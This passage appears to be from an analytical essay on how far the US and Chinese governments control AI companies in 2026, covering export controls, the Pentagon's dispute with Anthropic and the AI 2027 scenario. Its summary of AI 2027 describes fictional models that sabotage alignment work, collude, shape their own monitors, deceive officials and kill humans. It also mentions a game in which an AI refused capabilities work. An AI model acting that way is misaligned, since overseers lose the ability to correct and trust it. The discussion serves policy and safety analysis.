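The Act once allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president who wanted to seize an AI company would therefore need another law or would have to claim the power without one.

In April 1952, with a strike about to stop steel production during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. In June the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, that he could not do so without authority from Congress. A law that let the government requisition property was in force at the time, but the administration had considered its procedures too slow and hadn't used them. A president who seized an AI company today without authority from Congress would probably lose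 in court too.

But the case took about eight weeks, and for AI that delay could matter more than the ruling. When Truman lost, the owners got their mills back. If officials spent eight weeks inside an AI company, they could copy its models' weights, and a court that later ordered them to delete every copy would have trouble checking that they had.

Congress could authorize a seizure, but the government would still have to pay. The Fifth Amendment forbids taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which usually means its market value. Buying Nvidia at its October market value would cost almost as much as the federal government spends in a year. The government may also have to pay for taking temporary control. It ran the Pewee Coal Company's mine for several months in 1943 to end a strike, and in 1951 the Supreme Court made the government pay for losses it had caused.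 Trade secrets can count as property, so a company might demand payment for model weights it had to hand over.

By contrast, the government usually owes no compensation for ordinary regulation, such as refusing a licence, demanding a safety test or forbidding a sale abroad, even when it makes a business less valuable. It has to pay only if a rule goes so far that a court treats it as a taking. This is a strong reason to expect officials to prefer soft nationalization.

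### Export controls and contracts

Export controls are quicker to use than the Defense Production Act. Officials can require a licence before a company sends listed technology abroad, and under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as an export. AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a strict rule on model weights could determine who is allowed to work on them. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, describes the shock in Europe in June 2026 when the US government temporarily placed such controls on Anthropic's most capable models. But officials can't use export controls to make a company build or lend anything, and the controls generally don't apply to technology that is already public.

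The government can set conditions on the AI it buys. In January 2026 the defence secretary told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into all its AI contracts within 180 days, which would stop suppliers from forbidding particular military uses. A company can refuse and lose the business. The damage depends on how much it sells to the government and whether its rivals accept the terms. Several rivals reportedly did, at least for unclassified work. Competition among AI companies gives officials leverage, which they would lose if they merged the companies.

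Some critics think milder forms of control would damage the industry as well. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* argues that reviews and licences would stifle new firms and reward companies with friends in government. If so, soft nationalization would cause some of the harm to innovation that is supposed to deter officials from outright ownership. Triolo warns that if Washington can delay or withdraw American models without explanation, foreign customers may prefer Chinese models that they can download and keep.

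### How China steers its AI companies

Triolo thinks Chinese officials have much more power over private firms than American officials do, so they have less need to own them. He calls their approach state steering. Some people in Washington assume that the Chinese government could take over its AI companies overnight, which he considers partly true but mostly misleading.

China exercises this control partly through licensing. A company must pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering an AI service to the Chinese public. More than 700 generative models had completed the process by the end of 2025, according to Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security. China therefore already has a form of the release approval that Triolo places in the second American stage, and its AI industry has continued to advance quickly.

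The state also influences the supply of computing power. It can build large data centres, lease capacity and decide which projects get it, and it can have state-owned enterprises buy from favoured companies. After Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Chinese officials discouraged AI companies in China from buying it because they wanted to create demand for Chinese chips. This is better evidence of steering than the filing rules are, because officials were asking the companies to accept chips worse than the H200 for the sake of a national goal.

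Chinese officials can also use party channels and informal administrative guidance to give instructions on matters that no published rule covers, which comes close to residual control. American officials mostly have specific rights, such as the right to see test results or block an export, and the company decides everything else. If a Chinese company received the grid operator's request, its founders would probably ask an official before answering, even if no rule required it.

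Ownership could still become attractive to Beijing, and Triolo gives five conditions under which officials might consider tougher measures. A company might become indispensable and resist guidance, especially on military or security matters. A model might cause a serious safety or political incident. War or an acute crisis might break out over Taiwan, or sanctions might threaten the supply of chips. American companies might cross a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with other priorities. Finally, Chinese companies might escape supervision by using foreign data centres, clouds or investors.

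Even then, he expects officials to begin with tighter licences, mandatory access and direct instructions. Their main reason for restraint is that the companies need elite engineers, many of them back from abroad, who want freedom to experiment and contact with researchers elsewhere. A nationalized company that lost its best people could fall behind even with plenty of state computing power. Chinese policy documents emphasize pay, movement between companies and research institutes, and support for private firms, which suggests that officials know this.

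Later events in 2026 fit the forecast fairly well. Beijing announced draft export controls, which Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, a Washington think tank, saw as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for models that anyone can download. Such controls would give officials a say over what companies may release abroad without changing who owns them.

The Chinese state has also moved towards buying shares. Zhang (2026), in *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*, reports that a state-backed AI fund was close to investing in DeepSeek's first round of outside funding. A small stake can matter more in China than in the United States. In 2021 a state-backed investor received a board seat after buying 1% of an important ByteDance subsidiary. The stake gave officials a regular place in the company's decisions, but their power to compel the company did not come from the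 stake.

Triolo fears that China will direct its companies so heavily that it stifles them, and that the United States will do too little until a crisis forces a rushed and legally doubtful intervention. Each government may also interpret the other's measures as militarization. In June, the White House issued a memorandum telling the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) treated it as part of a broader American turn from deregulation to security.

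### Whether access and pressure amount to control

Both forecasts assume that a government with enough access and leverage will end up in control. A veto does give officials influence over other decisions, because they can agree to approve a release only if the company first gives the army a copy or drops a foreign customer.

To bargain well, officials have to know what to ask for. A nuclear inspector knows what a safe reactor looks like, but one of Triolo's triggers is a training run that officials can't evaluate themselves. Officials who rely on a company's reports could approve every training run without understanding what they had approved. Superintelligence would make this worse, because a company's AI could write reports that no official could check. Seeing what a company is doing therefore gives the government much less than control unless it has experts, and probably AI systems, that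 don't depend on the company.

Dependence can also work in the company's favour. Triolo expects officials to demand override rights once the armed forces rely on AI models. But an army that can't operate without a particular model depends on its supplier as Hart's power plant depends on the only coal mine nearby. If only the company's engineers can maintain the model, officials will hesitate before punishing the company. The government is in a much stronger position when several companies offer similar models and it can switch between them within weeks.

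Neither forecast puts a probability on nationalization. The researchers who proposed soft nationalization thought it too early to predict outcomes with confidence, and Triolo says only that several pressures are converging in the late 2020s. Both forecasts are therefore harder to score than Aschenbrenner's, which at least names years. A company can accept many new rules and agreements and still make every important decision, so the number of them is weak evidence of state control. It is more informative to watch what happens when a company refuses something officials badly want, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026.

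## What the US government did in 2026

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms was the first of several disputes and deals between the US government and AI companies in 2026. Officials also set up a voluntary system for seeing new models early, forced two models offline for 18 days, discussed owning shares in AI companies, and signed an accord with six technology firms. These episodes are evidence about whether officials can get what they want from AI companies without owning them. Officials' legal powers often did not match what they achieved.

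### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and officials were already using its Claude models in classified settings when the dispute over the terms of use began. The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allowed. On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept that demand. Anthropic refused on February 26.

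Both sides agreed that the armed forces should be able to use Claude. They disagreed about who decides on legal uses that Anthropic objects to, so the dispute was largely about residual control.

Hegseth had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act but instead used procurement law, which lets the government reject a supplier but not command one. On March 3 he formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion.

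The Pentagon had issued two designations under different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in northern California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). The judge thought that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon was punishing the company for criticizing its views on AI. But on September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

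Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Any company that trains and updates its own model could do the same to its model, so officials might use this reasoning against another supplier they were in a dispute with. The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems, but doesn't entitle it to what Hegseth had asked for, a version of Claude without the two prohibitions.

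Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon. It was a legal victory, but neither side got what it had wanted in February. The Pentagon has to manage without Claude, and Anthropic kept its prohibitions but lost a customer. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth less than 1% of its annual revenue rate in April. The designation probably costs it more than losing the contract did, because it also restricts defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

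Some officials apparently still wanted Anthropic's models. The Cairo Review notes that reports in early June suggested the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. The agency is part of the Defense Department, which had declared Anthropic a risk three months earlier. The 180 days hadn't run out, so this use may not have broken any order, but it suggests that the Pentagon gave up something it valued.

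Anthropic said after the September ruling that it was considering further review. The exclusion appears to have stayed in force into December.

### Early access to new models

In May the White House drafted an executive order that would have asked companies to give the government new models 90 days before release. Trump abandoned the draft, and on June 2 he signed a version that cut the period to 30 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

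Under the order, the National Security Agency and two civilian agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can hack. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The company that built it may then let the government use it for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company does. After that, the model goes to "trusted partners", organizations that the company chooses with officials' help and that get the model before the public does.

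The order gives officials almost no formal authority over the companies. It instructs government agencies, so a company could ignore the whole system without breaking any rule. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, quotes a clause saying that nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Companies have good reasons to take part. They want the government's help with chips, electricity and permits, and they sell to it. OpenAI said within days that it would comply, according to Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026). Several AI executives reportedly came to believe that officials expected early access and regular consultation before any major launch. The Cairo Review calls the result "state access without formal state control". Another law firm, Ropes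 & Gray, similarly says in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the secret tests and the review period give the government a permanent system for examining models, even though nobody has to submit one. An official has since said that the framework is final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

The test measures only hacking ability. The system would not cover a model that could help someone make a bioweapon, or that could do AI research by itself, unless it was also good at hacking. If officials found something alarming during the 30 days, the order would give them no power to stop the release. They would have to persuade the company or use another law.

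The order would slightly change the founders' answer to the allied grid operator who wants an unreleased model by morning. The operator would be asking for early access, and officials now expect a say in who gets it. The founders could still legally lend the copy overnight, but if they had joined the voluntary system, they would probably call officials in Washington first.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

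Ten days after Trump signed the order, officials used export controls to stop two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and a version for the general public called Fable 5. Anthropic had launched both on June 9. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic look for ways around Fable's safeguards.

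At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. According to John's *Claude Fable 5 is back online, the US lifts controls* (2026), the jailbreak could make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's cloud division reportedly took the matter to senior officials. Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and owns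 part of the company, so an investor appears to have helped start a government action that took Anthropic's best product off the market.

Anthropic argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find them without any jailbreak. It added that by this standard almost no company could release a new model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the flaw down, and outsiders can't easily judge its claims because the government never published its evidence. The Cairo Review says officials may have had secret information about Chinese access to Mythos, but considers this unlikely to have been the main reason.

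Anthropic nevertheless obeyed the export control the same evening. In February it had refused the Pentagon's request to change a contract, but defying an export control can be a crime.

Miller reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Anthropic had worked with regulators and added a new classifier, a program that screens for attempts to write exploits. Officials had no clear legal power to demand a particular safeguard, but they controlled when the model could return.

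Officials had more influence here than in any other episode of the year. They needed no new law to stop a commercial model that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people could use. Anthropic was able to offer the model again in under three weeks, but it won no ruling that would prevent officials from stopping a model the same way again. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they can check their users' nationality.

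If AI companies build such checks, a similar directive would do less damage because they could keep serving Americans. Companies would find it harder to work around the restriction on foreign employees. Researchers from abroad can't easily help build the next model if they aren't allowed to use the current one, so a long restriction could slow training as well as sales. The June directive ended too soon to test this.

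Anthropic said in its statement that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. Such a law would give officials more formal authority than they had in June, but it might leave them less room to improvise because they would have to show their evidence.

### Talk of public stakes

On June 5, a week before the Fable directive, Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said. Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, had argued for public ownership days earlier. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, interprets Trump's remarks as endorsing the same logic. Trump also had political reasons to consider taking shares, since his own supporters had spent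 months attacking AI companies over lost jobs, copyright and the power of a few technologists.

OpenAI was reportedly discussing a 5% government stake in the company. A company might welcome such a stake because the government, which also regulates it, would then gain from the company's success.

The government would almost certainly need the companies' agreement to take shares in them. No ordinary power lets a president order a private firm to issue shares to the government, and seizing existing shares would raise the same problems of authority and compensation that make full nationalization difficult. In August 2025 the administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants that the government had already awarded but not yet paid. The leading AI companies don't depend on grants, so officials would have to offer them something else, such as contracts or lighter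 regulation.

Congress has shown some interest in going further. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. The Cairo Review sees this as an early sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate plan.

Talk of the US government taking shares in AI companies does not appear to have led to a stake by December 2026. It may still have had some influence on the companies, since a company that expects the government to ask for shares has a reason to stay on good terms with it, but there is little direct evidence of that.

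### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now includes xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies promised "robust internal controls", independent external auditors to check whether the controls work, and a committee of each company's board to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

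Much of the accord came from the industry. Drawing on reports in Semafor and Politico, Stan (2026) recounts in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the idea came out of a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support for it. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. The final one-page accord contained no penalties or dates.

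Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers, didn't sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch where the others agreed to it. Researchers at one of the two companies set off the Fable episode.

The accord gave officials no new legal authority, and several signatories were already doing some of what it describes. On the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The companies may have gained more from the accord than officials did, if it made legislation seem less urgent. The text does say that it may eventually make sense to codify the steps in law.

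Officials later got the companies to accept deadlines. On December 3 the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, met the six signatories, which agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The controls are supposed to ensure, among other things, that models don't access computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies made a weaker promise about reviewing compliance, saying they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to do so by the end of January.

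Under this schedule, the companies hire the auditors a month before the standards are due. The companies also write those standards and choose and pay the auditors. Companies pay their financial auditors too, but those auditors follow accounting rules written by someone else and can lose their licences for ignoring them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the commitments remain voluntary and set no date by which an auditor must finish.

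A public promise can still have some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. A company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned would risk FTC action, but one that hired a lenient auditor would probably be safe.

### A power to block training, and a new Congress

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would go well beyond the accord. Frontier companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block training that was too risky. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause.

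None of the year's episodes gave officials the power to block training. The June order applies once a company has a model to show, the Fable directive came after a launch, and the Pentagon's dispute was over how it could use an existing model. If AI companies come to rely on unreleased models for their own research, the most important decisions may come before any release, and a government that can act only on releases would act too late to affect them.

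David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", where rules end up serving the firms they are meant to restrain, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei's proposed rules are for frontier companies, including Anthropic, so they wouldn't obviously drive out small rivals. But making every leading company wait equally long tends to preserve their current order, and Anthropic is at or near the front. The objection therefore has some force against the waiting period, but less against a power to block training. Officials could use that power against Anthropic as readily as against anyone else, and after the events of February and June, its executives can't expect them to use it gently.

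Such a law became more likely when the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. They take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), strong AI legislation is now much more likely, and campaign groups favouring AI safety did well while the industry's own groups did poorly. Trump could still veto any bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

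Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature, so it may learn more about AI before the election affects who controls it. The law firm WilmerHale expects both hearings and subpoenas, with AI at the top of the new Congress's agenda (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). Committees could ask the companies what their unreleased models can do and ask the Commerce Department what evidence it had against Fable 5.

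### Who makes the decisions in December 2026

Control of an AI system consists of several separate decisions, and officials gained influence over some of them more than others.

| Decision | Who makes it | What officials can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| What to train | The company | Very little, apart from restricting foreign staff |
| When to release a model | The company | Ask to see it up to 30 days early, and restrict foreign access |
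| What customers may use it for | The company | Stop buying it, and keep it out of Pentagon work |
| How to change it | The company | Bargain for changes while a restriction is in force |
| When to shut it down | The company | Cut off foreign users, which in June meant shutting it down for everyone |

In 2026 the US government became much better at restricting AI companies. Officials took a leading model off the market in one evening and shut a supplier out of defence work, an exclusion that a court upheld. They were less successful at making a company do something it had refused to do. The Pentagon never got Claude without the two prohibitions. The evidence is thin because both confrontations involved Anthropic, which may be unusually willing to refuse.

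The public record probably understates the government's influence, because there is no lawsuit when a company quietly complies. Several of Anthropic's rivals reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, and outsiders cannot tell how many launches companies delayed or changed after an official called.

Even so, the events fit the forecasts of soft nationalization better than Aschenbrenner's forecast of a merged project. On Triolo's scale, the government has a good deal of visibility and has begun to have a say over releases, though without a settled legal basis. The stronger prediction, that officials get their way on important decisions, held for Fable 5 but not for the Pentagon's terms.

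A passive minority stake would not change any entry in the table. When Intel announced its 2025 deal, it said the government would have no board seat or special rights to information and would vote with the board on most matters. A passive 5% stake in an AI company worth $1 trillion would be worth $50 billion, less than 1% of annual federal spending. The stake would pay out little while the company reinvested its earnings, but it could become very valuable if AI took over much of the world's work.

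A stake could even make officials more reluctant to use their existing powers. If the government had owned part of Anthropic in June, it would have lost money by taking Fable 5 offline, and if it owned part of only one company, it would face complaints whenever it restricted a rival.

Officials who wanted control would do better to ask for a golden share, as the government did when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025. That share gives the president a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto a model release or the start of a large training run without owning 5% of the company or having any claim on its profits.

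## Scenarios in which officials and company leaders share control

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a closer partnership than a golden share would create, in which a joint committee of officials and company executives decides what the most capable AI may do. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its millions of readers include Vice President JD Vance.

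"AI 2027" follows OpenBrain, an invented American company three to nine months ahead of its American competitors, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the "race" ending, AI takes over and kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee of ten to twenty people controls superintelligence.

AI 2027 presents its race ending as closer to the expected outcome. That ending was written first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. The slowdown ending, in which officials and company leaders share control, was added as a best guess at how people could stay in control from the same starting point. AI 2027 acknowledges that this more hopeful ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, the work of getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend, and does not recommend the course it describes.

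### How the company and the White House come to depend on each other

AI 2027 describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose executives make almost every decision in 2026. The Defense Department begins buying from the company late that year but gets no say over training. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of its research on algorithms, and keeps it from the public. About 200 people at the company, 50 government officials and a number of Chinese spies know what the model can do.

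OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to officials in February because the executive branch is practically the only body that can still stop the company. Congress and the courts are too slow, divided or poorly informed. The White House can also help the company by removing bureaucratic obstacles, assisting with security and blocking state laws. Officials want Agent-2 for cyberwarfare. A staff memo gives the president a range of options up to full nationalization, but his advisers from the technology industry talk him out of nationalization, and he only adds security requirements to the company's contract.

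Chinese spies then steal the model, and officials take a larger role. Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team, employees need clearances, and by August the government is wiretapping them. None of this gives officials a say over what the company trains. When trailing companies ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down, the president sides with OpenBrain. He also starts to wonder whether the AIs are loyal. The company assures him that they are, but he has no independent way to check.

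In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is sabotaging the work meant to keep it under control. Somebody leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The White House, worried about both a rogue AI and an overly powerful company, amends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after employees protest. Backing off is one of the less convincing steps in the story, because most of OpenBrain's staff can no longer contribute usefully to its research by then. A threat to quit should have lost much of its force, though employees could still embarrass the White House by talking to reporters.

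Events in 2026 partly support the scenario in *AI 2027*. The directive against Fable 5 showed how quickly the executive branch can stop a company. But the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because other companies were willing to supply it, whereas the officials in the scenario have only one supplier they really want.

### What the Oversight Committee can do

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess Agent-4. Engineers lock the memory that half a million copies share, so the copies can no longer coordinate easily. Outside researchers then question isolated copies, which contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and replaces it with a less capable model whose reasoning people can read.

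As a result, OpenBrain loses its lead over DeepCent. In November the president therefore uses the Defense Production Act to close the advanced AI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. "AI 2027" calls this a form of soft nationalization, though it looks more like the merged project that Aschenbrenner predicts. The paper concedes that the plan works only because the other chief executives cooperate. They accept token payments, file no lawsuits and receive places in the new organization. In effect, they trade their shareholders' property for personal power, and the shareholders would very likely sue.

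The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Its power over the AI comes from the "Spec", OpenBrain's version of a constitution. The committee adopts several rules:

- The full committee must approve any change to the Spec.
- An order that the committee has formally approved outranks an order from any individual project leader.
- The models must not help anyone change the goals of future models without approval.
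- Every member can read the logs of all conversations with the most powerful models, with help from staff and AI assistants.

Under these rules, a project leader could probably order the AI one night to lend a copy of itself to the allied grid operator. Other members could find the order in the logs the next morning and get the committee to overrule it, although a copy on someone else's machines is hard to take back. The committee as a whole therefore has residual control, and individual members have it only until their colleagues notice what they have ordered.

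The rules protect committee members from one another, since nobody can secretly ask a superintelligence how to outmanoeuvre the rest, but they do much less to protect people outside the committee. In May 2028 the project releases a superhuman model with secret instructions to improve public opinion of AI. The committee also decides how candidates in that year's presidential election may use AI. It gives both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because members might otherwise go to the press. The election stays mostly fair because enough members want it to, and the vice president wins.

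Investors get rich in this ending, and some become trillionaires, but they do not gain control and still rank below the few people who direct the AIs.

Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether the committee eventually gives up its power. A member who favours democracy could warn Congress about a plot, and Congress would have real influence as long as the committee was divided, because the AIs wouldn't all be working for one side. But ambitious members could purge their colleagues or buy them off, and members who had broken the law on their way to power might fear what investigators with their own superintelligence would find. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the members would probably settle the matter among themselves in 2028, whether or not outsiders could tell.

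### Why nobody is in control after the race

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose real goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4.

The committee keeps its formal authority but loses any independent source of information. Agent-5 has designed much of the system that monitors it, and it produces whatever evidence will make the members trust it. Some of the older models meant to monitor it can't keep up, and Agent-4 is colluding with it. The members give Agent-5 more autonomy because nothing bad has happened and because China is only a few months behind.

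In the race ending of AI 2027, cabinet officials, generals and the most powerful members of Congress talk to an AI called Agent-5 for hours a day by the end of 2027. In 2028 it still needs permission for major decisions, and almost always gets it. It persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about the United States, and both countries give their AIs more control over their defences. In 2029 the two sides agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor that is supposed to serve everyone but serves the old AIs. The successor kills nearly all humans in mid-2030.

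In this scenario, the last plausible chance for people to keep control comes in December 2027, a month of booming growth and unusually friendly politics. About two and a half years later, no law has changed and officials are still signing the orders, though people have been without control since that chance passed.

### The choices that decide who is in charge

Several decisions in the story could easily have gone differently.

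| Decision | What happens in *AI 2027* | Likely effect of the opposite choice |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to nationalize OpenBrain, February 2027 | The president leaves it private | Officials direct training eight months before the committee exists |
| Whether to replace the chief executive, October 2027 | The White House backs off | The president's own choice runs the company, and executives are a weaker check on him |
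| Whether to keep using Agent-4, October 2027 | A 6–4 vote, one way in each ending | Humans keep control or lose it |
| Whether rivals give up their computing power, November 2027 (slowdown only) | Their chief executives accept seats | Several companies go on building advanced AI |
| Whether to keep the election fair, 2028 (slowdown only) | Both parties get equal access | The committee chooses the next president |

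Ten members vote in AI 2027, and if only two changed their minds, one ending would become the other. There might have been no vote at all if the researchers had missed the sabotage, which AI 2027 considers a very plausible outcome. AI 2027 also leaves out a secret attempt by a few insiders to make the AIs loyal to themselves, though some of OpenBrain's leaders consider one.

The committee matters so much because AI research moves quickly. In AI 2027, Agent-4 is producing a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027, and in the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives about seven months later. Anthropic's case against the Pentagon took nearly that long to go from the formal designation to the appeal ruling. At that pace, courts and legislatures can do little except review what a few people have already decided. AI 2027 treats it as plausible that this stretch of progress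 could be up to five times slower or faster. If it took five years instead of one, it would include at least one presidential election and two congressional ones.

One committee can control everything because a single company is clearly ahead. If three companies had similar models, the executives on any one committee would have less to bargain with. OpenBrain could also pause without giving a foreign rival the lead if the other American companies kept going, but its committee would not control what they built.

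People keep taking risks because a rival is close behind. DeepCent is two months behind when the committee votes, and everyone who wants to continue mentions this. If the lead were two years, the case for keeping a suspicious model running would be very weak.

### What such a story is evidence for

A scenario can show that a path is coherent. *AI 2027* describes how a private company and a government could drift into joint control of superintelligence without a coup or a vote in Congress. Each side has an understandable motive at every step, and critics can point to a specific step that seems wrong, such as the employees' protests.

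A detailed scenario such as *AI 2027* can't show that the path it describes is likely. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that he sees value in working out specific hypotheses in detail, even if a particular one is unlikely. If an ending depends on five choices, and each has a 70% chance of going the way the story needs, given the ones before it, the whole sequence has a chance of about 17%. The outcome may still be more likely than that, because other sequences could also end with a small committee in charge, but a single story can't be used to work out how much more likely.

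AI 2027 also drew on tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments, companies and AIs. It credits these games with forcing its writers to be more concrete and giving them a better sense of the strategic situation. In one game that a player later described, the Trump administration took over the company, and the American AI refused to do any more work on AI capabilities until people it trusted were in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's progress. Neither published ending contains anything like this. The game is weak evidence about real AI systems, because a person was deciding what the AI would do, but it suggests that two endings cover only a small part of the possibilities.

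### How the authors have revised their forecasts

The AI Futures Project now tracks a milestone at which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The scenario places a slightly stronger milestone in March 2027. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the tracked milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the next update, in mid-2026, events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and the project calculated that a 75% pace would put the milestone in mid-2027.

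A delay could change who is in charge. In the story, seven months pass between the automation of coding and the committee's vote. If coding were automated in mid-2028 and the interval stayed the same, the vote would come around January 2029, when a new president takes office.

Two of the group's wrong predictions are relevant to who controls AI. The scenario has China merging its best AI researchers into one state-backed effort from mid-2026, which the group thinks has not happened. Chinese models are about seven months behind, though, close to the six months it predicted. The group's biggest error was about public concern, at least as measured by the survey it had chosen. In the slowdown ending, public pressure helps persuade the committee to stop, so weaker concern would make that ending less likely. The group still thinks people care much more about AI than they did a year earlier.

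The group has clarified that its dates assume the fastest technically feasible progress and no government action to slow it, so they can't be used to predict whether officials will intervene.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which its announcement describes as a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both can inspect. Existing companies still train the models, but the two governments set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the likely outcome without such action is "oligarchy or extinction". Around 2040 in the scenario, once everyone is very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching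 nuclear weapons, while humans continue to make ordinary policy.

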